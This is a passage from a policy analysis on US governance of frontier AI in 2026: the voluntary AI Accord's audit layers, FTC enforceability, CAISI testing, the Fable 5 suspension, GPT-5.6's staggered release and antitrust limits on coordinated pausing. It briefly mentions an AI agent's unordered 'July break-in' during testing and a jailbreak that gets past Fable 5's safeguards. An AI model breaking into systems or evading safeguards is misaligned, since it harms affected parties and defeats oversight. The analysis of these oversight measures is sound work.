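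The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the danger that a model will break into other systems.
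2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In 2023 the companies promised particular practices, such as rewards for people who report flaws. The Accord instead describes a system for checking whatever controls a company chooses. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that banks, public companies and manufacturers already use this kind of system, and that it may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

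But the auditor's task is to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully give a good report to a company whose weak controls work as designed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This is the only part of the Accord that has the companies work together, since each of the four layers operates within a single company. It could be the most useful part, because if the companies agreed on minimum controls, auditors could measure all of them against the same requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

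The signatories accept that "over time" it may make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations. Crowell & Moring read this as stopping short of supporting legislation now. The signatories add that they are committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them.

### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord had no deadlines when it was signed. It has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, and it puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance. Trump said on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not explain how it would work.

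The third layer has the largest gaps. The Accord names no auditors and sets no rules on their qualifications, methods or independence from the companies that pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, an evaluator might agree to examine only a few risks, or might have helped design the controls it is judging. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the omissions are plain from the Accord's text.

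The drafters could have followed a more precise framework. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI defined four levels of assurance in its founding framework and argued that credible audits require secure access to non-public information. A signatory could have promised an audit at one of these levels, and outsiders would have known how far to trust the result.

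Companies may also keep the audit reports secret, so the public would have to trust a company's own account of what its auditor found. The board committee does not have to publish anything either. The Accord has no instructions on what directors should do about a serious fault, so they could learn of one and still approve the model's release.

The Accord does improve on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an outside auditor might see a company's internal evidence, whereas Wang and colleagues had only public documents. The public can benefit only if the auditor is free to report what it finds.

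### Whether the FTC could enforce a promise

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, but a company that misleads customers about how it follows the Accord could break consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often used it against companies that broke their privacy promises.

Under a policy it adopted in 1983, the FTC has to show that a company's claim, omission or conduct was likely to mislead customers who were behaving reasonably. It also has to show that the claim, omission or conduct was material, which means likely to affect what customers choose to buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

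The FTC would have the easiest case against a company that tells customers an independent auditor checks its controls when it has hired nobody. That is a specific claim about the present, and a business choosing an AI supplier would care whether it was true. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce, because the company could argue about what the word means. A promise about the future is also difficult to enforce, because a company that later changes its mind did not necessarily mislead anyone when it made the promise. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company kept advertising the promise after abandoning it.

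A company that uses the Accord to reassure customers would also find it hard to argue that it made its promises to the president and not to them. The Accord's opening lines mention building trust with customers and the public, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted that it should give people more confidence in each company's technology.

Even if the FTC won, the remedy would usually be weak. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. Most cases end in a settlement in which the company agrees not to repeat the deception and accepts some monitoring, often for 20 years. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main shortcut for making companies repay customers. Large penalties usually come only when a company violates an existing order. Facebook, for example, paid no fine in 2011 when it settled charges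 that it had broken privacy promises, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

In the payoff table, a first breach would therefore reduce a company's payoff very little. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the FTC can act against a misleading promise but not against a company that never made one. Companies can also openly withdraw a promise without breaking the law, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law, and some, including California's, can seek penalties for a first offence.

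Bringing a federal case would also be politically awkward. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is working with the same companies to carry out the Accord.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton heads it, and its other leaders are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of these six is from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

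The Force must consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which means by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Trump created the Force without an act of Congress, so it cannot itself fine a company that keeps an incident secret. But it can pressure companies through the president, and some of its members lead agencies with their own powers.

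Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). At the commission he was mostly pro-business, but he also brought enforcement cases against cryptocurrency companies. He therefore knows a system in which companies hire outside auditors and a federal agency can punish false statements. The Accord also has outside auditors, but no federal agency to punish false statements.

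He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with AI's dangers. This is an argument against pacing, at least if rivals abroad do not slow down too. It is compatible with the Accord, which does not limit speed. But a lead helps only if companies use some of it for safety work, and the Accord does not require them to.

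Trump has argued that a slowdown could help Chinese companies and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. The second argument does not apply to the July break-in, which no person ordered.

### What had happened by December 2026

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them from a White House statement:

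- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

These dates fill one of the Accord's gaps. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and one that has not will have missed a date it accepted. The promise about the board is looser, because a company can keep it by aiming to hold a meeting, even if it never holds one.

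Companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards that the auditors would check. This odd order could be useful if auditors have a say in those standards. But the standards are internal to each company, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The deadline for the standards falls one day before the Force's own report is due, so the Force could tell the public which companies had met it.

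Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in their embedded evaluators. The Accord deserves little credit for either programme, because both companies had promised these programmes 17 days before signing it.

OpenAI's programme also fits the third layer only loosely. Apollo Research's investigation is close to what the Accord describes, but Goodfire's research into how models work is not an audit of OpenAI's controls. The Accord does not define an audit, so OpenAI can count both as audits. Neither company's programme covers Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, which had until the end of December to hire their own auditors.

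### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

A pledge might prepare for a law by letting companies try a practice before a legislature requires it. According to the National Law Review's analysis, the Accord could serve this purpose. Congress could require the same four layers, and regulators could then set the missing rules on auditors' independence, methods and reports.

The voluntary commitments of 2023 seemed at first to be leading to legal requirements. Three months after the first companies signed, Biden issued an order that imposed a legal duty to report. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments. By October 2026, Congress had not replaced the order with a statute, though it was considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

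According to Crowell & Moring, that bill has much in common with the Accord, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. It also resembles state laws, some of which came before the Accord. Illinois, for example, adopted a law on 6 July 2026 that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries from 2028. Illinois had already adopted this law when the six companies promised audits, and the companies did not promise to publish the results.

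The opposite view is that pledges delay laws by making a problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can look like significant action when a company has changed nothing. The politics of the Accord fit this view. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release. As demands for regulation grew over the summer, the White House moved towards what he called "self-policing". Basu (2026) summed up the Accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

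It is harder to show that the Accord has delayed any particular law. Trump already opposed tighter rules and might have resisted a bill even without the Accord. The 2023 commitments did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing laws on frontier AI. Anthropic has also continued to ask for federal legislation since signing the Accord, and in November Amodei proposed a law that would go further.

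Each administration's goals seem to have mattered more than the pledge it obtained. After companies made their pledges, Biden issued a binding order, while Trump set up a task force and set dates for more voluntary steps. Two cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that a pledge leads to a law mainly when the officials who arranged it already want one.

The Accord could still help future legislators if auditors publish what they find in 2027. Congress will then learn which checks are practical, what they cost and how often they uncover something serious. It will learn almost nothing from the reports if they stay secret, and the companies could still cite the audits as a reason to delay legislation.

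## How does the government test models, and how voluntary is it?

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, but federal officials also test models, mostly through CAISI. No statute requires developers to take part in this testing. Yet in June 2026 a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a general release at the government's request.

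### How a model reaches CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first testing agreements in August 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Biden administration designed this testing to mirror the work of safety institutes in Britain and the European Union. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of announced participants to five. Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the Accord, were not among them.

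A model goes through roughly these steps:

1. The developer signs an agreement with CAISI that covers testing and joint research.
2. It gives CAISI access to a model before release, and CAISI may test the model again afterwards. The developer may reduce or remove the model's safeguards first, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, so that testers can measure what it is able to do even if the public version would refuse.
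3. CAISI tests mainly for risks to national security, above all help with hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons.
4. CAISI discusses its findings with the developer. When it announced the 2024 agreements, NIST said that the two companies would get feedback on possible safety improvements. The public used to see some of the results, but by August 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing them.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model. CAISI can advise against a release but has no power to forbid it.

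A chemistry test called DualChem illustrates the third step. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it in partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules, where the same knowledge could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use.

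Scale keeps the questions secret because models can learn the answers to a widely available test, which would make its scores meaningless. That is a good reason to hide the questions, but it does not require CAISI to hide the results.

### What the June 2026 order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Through the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it before everyone else.

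The order requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but it does not mention CAISI. The consultation requirement was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A draft that the White House rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30.

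The White House said the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline, but did not publish it. On 4 August officials went through the text with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know about its contents only from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, mainly for Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

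| | The order's text | The framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those the NSA's director designates after a classified test of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Timing | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review of a version as close to public release as possible |
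| Agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the scheme, and the NSA decides which models it covers | Officials from several parts of the administration review each model |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Refusal to take part | No stated consequence | No reported consequence |

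Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although Forlini, like many reporters, describes them as the period before its public release. The order does not limit how long those partners then have the model to themselves, so a developer that follows every step could wait well over 30 days between handing a model to the government and selling it to the public.

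A developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot stop the NSA from assessing it. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA may not tell the company the result, since the order requires it to share assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that being labelled a covered model "isn’t voluntary at all". He is right about the label, but the order attaches no duty to it.

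Section 3 says that nothing in the order authorises a licence or any other mandatory permission for releasing a model. But Section 5 leaves each agency's existing legal powers intact, so an official who wants to stop a release can still look for authority elsewhere, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

The order also leaves gaps in what the government will examine. Its test covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The reported framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Reviewing a nearly finished model is also too late to prevent accidents like the July break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the framework's final text contains no process for companies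 to report such incidents publicly.

Smaller developers and those that release open models, who were outside the meetings, also told Fortune (2026) that the scheme could favour large companies whose closed models look "government-approved". They have trouble preparing for rules they cannot read. Even companies at the August meeting could not photograph the document, and a month later their representatives were relying partly on memory.

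### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a letter from the government on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security authorities and ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

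Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to be sure of complying with the directive, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality at short notice. The directive did not tell it to shut the models down for Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The government's concern is less clear. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, in which a user asks the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

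RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, relays reports of a more serious problem. According to these reports, Amazon gave the administration a report on a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China might gain access to the model. The two accounts may describe the same report, since Anthropic also believed the government had been told of one potential jailbreak. But they differ on which model was at risk and how serious the risk was. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and the government did not give it written evidence that outsiders could check.

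In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks probably could not be prevented. In June it argued that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

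That argument is persuasive even if the government knew more than it told Anthropic. A company can prepare for a test when it knows the passing mark, but here the government took part in the tests, let the launch go ahead, and then acted on a standard it had not announced.

There is very little evidence about how the models returned. Forlini writes only that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the company made them available again. She does not say what Anthropic changed, whether the Commerce Department formally withdrew its directive, or whether new tests led to the models' return.

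Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

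OpenAI did not explain in its post why the government made the request. The most likely reason is concern about hacking, since OpenAI described Sol as its most capable model for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its own safety policy, but acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

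Other details come from press reports. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that around 20 organisations were approved. TechSpot, citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI's own wording implies less government control, because telling the government who will receive a model is different from asking its permission for each recipient.

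A source told Axios that CAISI ran further tests during the preview and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Late on 7 July OpenAI announced a general release, and the public got the models on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios's source said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

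Both descriptions can be accurate. The official was describing the law, under which OpenAI needed no approval, while the source was describing what OpenAI did, which was to wait until officials were satisfied. No public document records a legal order to OpenAI or any conditions for the wider release. The framework that was supposed to govern such cases did not yet exist.

### Why a company might say yes

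A developer may cooperate because it thinks the tests are worthwhile, wants federal business, or expects officials to compel it if it refuses. A company may have all three motives, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart while it keeps cooperating.

Some of the cooperation looks sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted testing nearly two years before the events of June 2026, and by August OpenAI was also asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that merely tolerated the tests would have little reason to ask for that. The request could also have a commercial motive, since a better-funded tester might finish sooner.

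There is less evidence about federal business. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks on the framework, who said that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That could equally mean getting contracts or being left alone. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5.6 preview does not mention contracts.

The timing of the GPT-5.6 preview is consistent with OpenAI fearing compulsion, since a competitor had just lost its two best models within hours of receiving a letter. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a refusal to cause a longer delay. But it did not say that anyone had threatened it, and it might have used the same words if it simply wanted to help officials finish their tests. A developer refusing a request and releasing its model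 without penalty would be much better evidence of how voluntary cooperation is, but neither episode includes a refusal.

For coordination, it matters more whether the same terms apply to every developer. In June the government acted against one company while its rivals could keep selling their models. A company in that position bears the whole disadvantage of caution, like the only company that holds back in the payoff table. A standard review could remove that disadvantage by delaying every developer equally. The voluntary framework does not guarantee equal delays, because a company that skips the review can reach the market a month or more before one that takes part. Even a universal review would not amount to pacing, because it would delay a model's release but not its internal use.

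### CAISI's money, people and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In six months, METR alone raised pledges of seven times CAISI's annual budget. CAISI's budget has to cover testing models from five of the world's richest companies, developing new tests and writing guidance. Spending all of it on testing would provide $2 million a year for each company.

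The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November NIST's head was running the centre as acting director. Other staff have left too. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" but gives no headcount, so the centre's budget is a better guide to its size.

Some of the expertise CAISI needs is secret. For example, judging whether a model could help attack a military network may require knowing about weaknesses that the government does not disclose. CAISI can get help from the NSA, and ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI developed October's guidance on training incidents with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. But the June order gives the NSA the classified tests and the decision about which models are covered, while CAISI has the agreements with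 developers and experience of testing their models. The scheme will therefore work well only if CAISI and the NSA share what they know.

More money would not solve every problem, because there is no standard way to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still pass that check, so testers have to examine every step, which takes far more work than marking answers to a list of questions.

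CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a president could use an influential tester either to restrain a company or to protect it.

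Interference would be easier to detect if the government agency that tests models published its results again. The agency tests Anthropic's models but publishes nothing, while METR, a private evaluator, can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval. A rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's precautions therefore learns more from METR than from the government.

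## Does antitrust law forbid AI developers to coordinate?

Antitrust law lets competitors work together on many things, including most safety research. AI developers risk breaking it when they agree to limit what they make or how fast they improve it, as they would in a joint slowdown. No court has decided whether AI companies may do this, so lawyers have to predict the answer from cases about oil, engineering, legal services and college sports.

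### What section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between at least two independent parties, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate section 1.

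Antitrust law can treat companies as having an agreement even if it is not written, secret or enforceable. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to restrict cheap showings of their films. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that accepting an invitation to join a common plan can count as an agreement. But companies that behave alike for separate reasons have not made an agreement. Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone is not enough.

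If there was an agreement, a court applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output are illegal whatever their justification. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The Supreme Court set out the steps in Ohio v. American Express (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, and the defendants must then show how it also helps competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

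Agreements to limit output are highly suspect because they usually have the same effect as fixing a price. When all the sellers of a product limit output together, buyers pay more or get less and can't turn to another seller. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause takes this form because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

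The companies could answer that a pause limits improvement, not quantity, since they would keep selling their existing models. But the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers in 1969 over a similar agreement, allegedly not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court decided which test applied.

An agreement among AI developers could escape the per se rule and still be illegal. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games, because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some things, but it still struck the limit down.

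### Two failed appeals to the public interest

In the 1970s, the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The argument failed even under the rule of reason, which considers only an agreement's effects on competition.

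FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990) was about lawyers whom the city of Washington, DC, paid to defend poor people. In 1983 about 100 of them agreed to refuse new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within two weeks. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the increase gave poor defendants better lawyers, but it still applied the per se rule. The lawyers could lobby the city for more money, but they could not jointly withhold their services to get it.

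The Court cited both decisions in NCAA v. Alston (2021), when it refused to give college sport special treatment for its social aims. Both decisions weigh against a pacing agreement, because AI companies would argue that competition makes a product unsafe, as the engineers did, and would withhold something from customers, as the lawyers did.

### Whether AI safety is different

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. A court might therefore view more favorably a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

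Harm to outsiders does not clearly distinguish a pause from the engineers' ban, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. The failed test is a better distinction, since the engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complicated, while a pause could be limited to models with a particular dangerous ability. The companies could also argue that pausing would lose them sales, whereas the trial lawyers were demanding higher fees for themselves.

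One appeals court has been more receptive to social aims. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League universities had agreed not to outbid each other for students with financial aid. In United States v. Brown University (1993), the court ordered a full review under the rule of reason, including of the claim that the agreement opened the universities to more students from poorer families. AI companies could similarly argue that customers want trustworthy models and that an agreement would help supply them. But the case settled before that review took place, and the decision does not bind courts in California, where several leading developers are based.

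Judges also have good reason to doubt a company's motives. Companies that stop racing save money, and the leader keeps its lead. Alaga and Schuett, whose 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing is the most developed, acknowledge that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its rivals back, and that a trailing company might do so to catch up.

### Four ways to pause after one failed test

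Suppose company A finds that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and stops training it. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, companies B and C would also pause similar work, restrict access to any similar models they already sell, and publish no related research.

The proposal has four versions. The first three columns below come from Alaga and Schuett, and the last follows Felstead's analysis.

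| Version | Who checks that companies pause | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Whistleblowers and the public | Each company | Low |
| The companies sign an agreement | The other companies | The companies together | High |
| All contract with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Intermediate |
| The law requires it | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

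In the first version, A publishes its test result, and B and C each decide what to do. If they pause because the result alarms them or because the public demands it, they have not made an agreement. The antitrust risk rises if the companies bargain in public. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A plaintiff could call this an offer. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose a truce on prices to its only large rival, even though the rival had not accepted. Alaga and Schuett therefore advise companies that report a dangerous capability not to mention their own plans to pause or encourage others to do so.

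In the second version, A, B and C have already signed a contract. A must notify the others, all three must pause, and any that refuses pays a penalty. This version is the easiest to challenge because the contract proves the agreement and states how the companies will limit their output. If A's model fails a test, B's customers lose access to a better model, even if B would have released its own. A vote on when to resume would add to the risk, since competitors would jointly choose when products return to the market.

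Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could instead promise their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that they will pause, as a condition of membership. They expect this to avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. The engineers' case is evidence against this, because the rule the Court struck down in it was also an association's rule for its members.

In the third version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If A's model fails the auditor's test, the auditor tells B and C to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement but warns that the companies' promises are still linked, because one company's failed test holds back another company's product. Courts can find a conspiracy even when the contracts are separate. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy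 among five book publishers, although Apple had signed a separate contract with each.

The antitrust risk would be lower if the auditor set its own tests, published the results and left each company to decide how to respond. But then, as in the first version, no company would have promised to pause.

In the fourth version, a statute requires A to stop and report, and B and C to stop too. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. An official's encouragement does not have the same effect. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that tacit approval by government employees would not have made the scheme legal. A slowdown that companies agreed on at a White House meeting could therefore still be illegal.

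### The features that make a pause work also prove the agreement

The four versions show a conflict between making a pause effective and keeping it lawful. A promise to hold back does little to restrain a company unless breaking it carries a penalty, and each company also needs to know whether its rivals are keeping their promises. But Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices, checks and penalties to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

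Price-fixing cartels also need to detect cheating. In the 1990s, makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, reported their monthly sales to one another so each could see whether the others were exceeding their agreed shares. A system that reports how much computing power each developer uses for training would look uncomfortably similar, though its purpose is different.

Embedded evaluators avoid this problem if each company decides independently to admit them. Holland & Knight notes that this first step of Amodei's plan requires no coordination between competitors. But if the companies later agreed on a speed limit, the evaluators' reports would show in detail what each had promised and whether it complied.

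The legal risk also depends on how a limit is designed. The firm describes a possible rule that would require a model with a certain capability to pass specified safety checks before its developer goes further. That resembles a product standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason, and a company that passes the checks can go as fast as it likes. A cap on computing power looks more like a production quota, because it applies however safe the model is. The cap would be easier to verify and would slow development more directly, so the companies would again have to choose between a stronger limit and a safer legal position.

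### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit to test these questions alleges an agreement that may not exist. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for any of these products.

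Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's 12 September essay as an offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as acceptances. They say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the July letter, in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as the Associated Press reported.

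Much of the case concerns what the companies said about antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk.

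The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court told the engineers something similar. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. They want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove.

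### The obstacles to proving agreement and injury

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is that the statements contain no terms. Nobody named a speed, a starting date or a model that a company would hold back. Amodei said that agreed limits would need government support, which suggests that he did not think he was already making an agreement. Musk replied in three words and later said that research was unlikely to slow. Altman's remark about not waiting referred to "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean proving that models are safe.

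The plaintiffs can answer some of these points. Under Interstate Circuit, companies can join a plan by accepting an invitation, and making the deal in public would not excuse it. Lehane's statement is their best evidence of direct contact, but it does not mention SpaceXAI, and companies can work together on tests or warnings without agreeing on speed.

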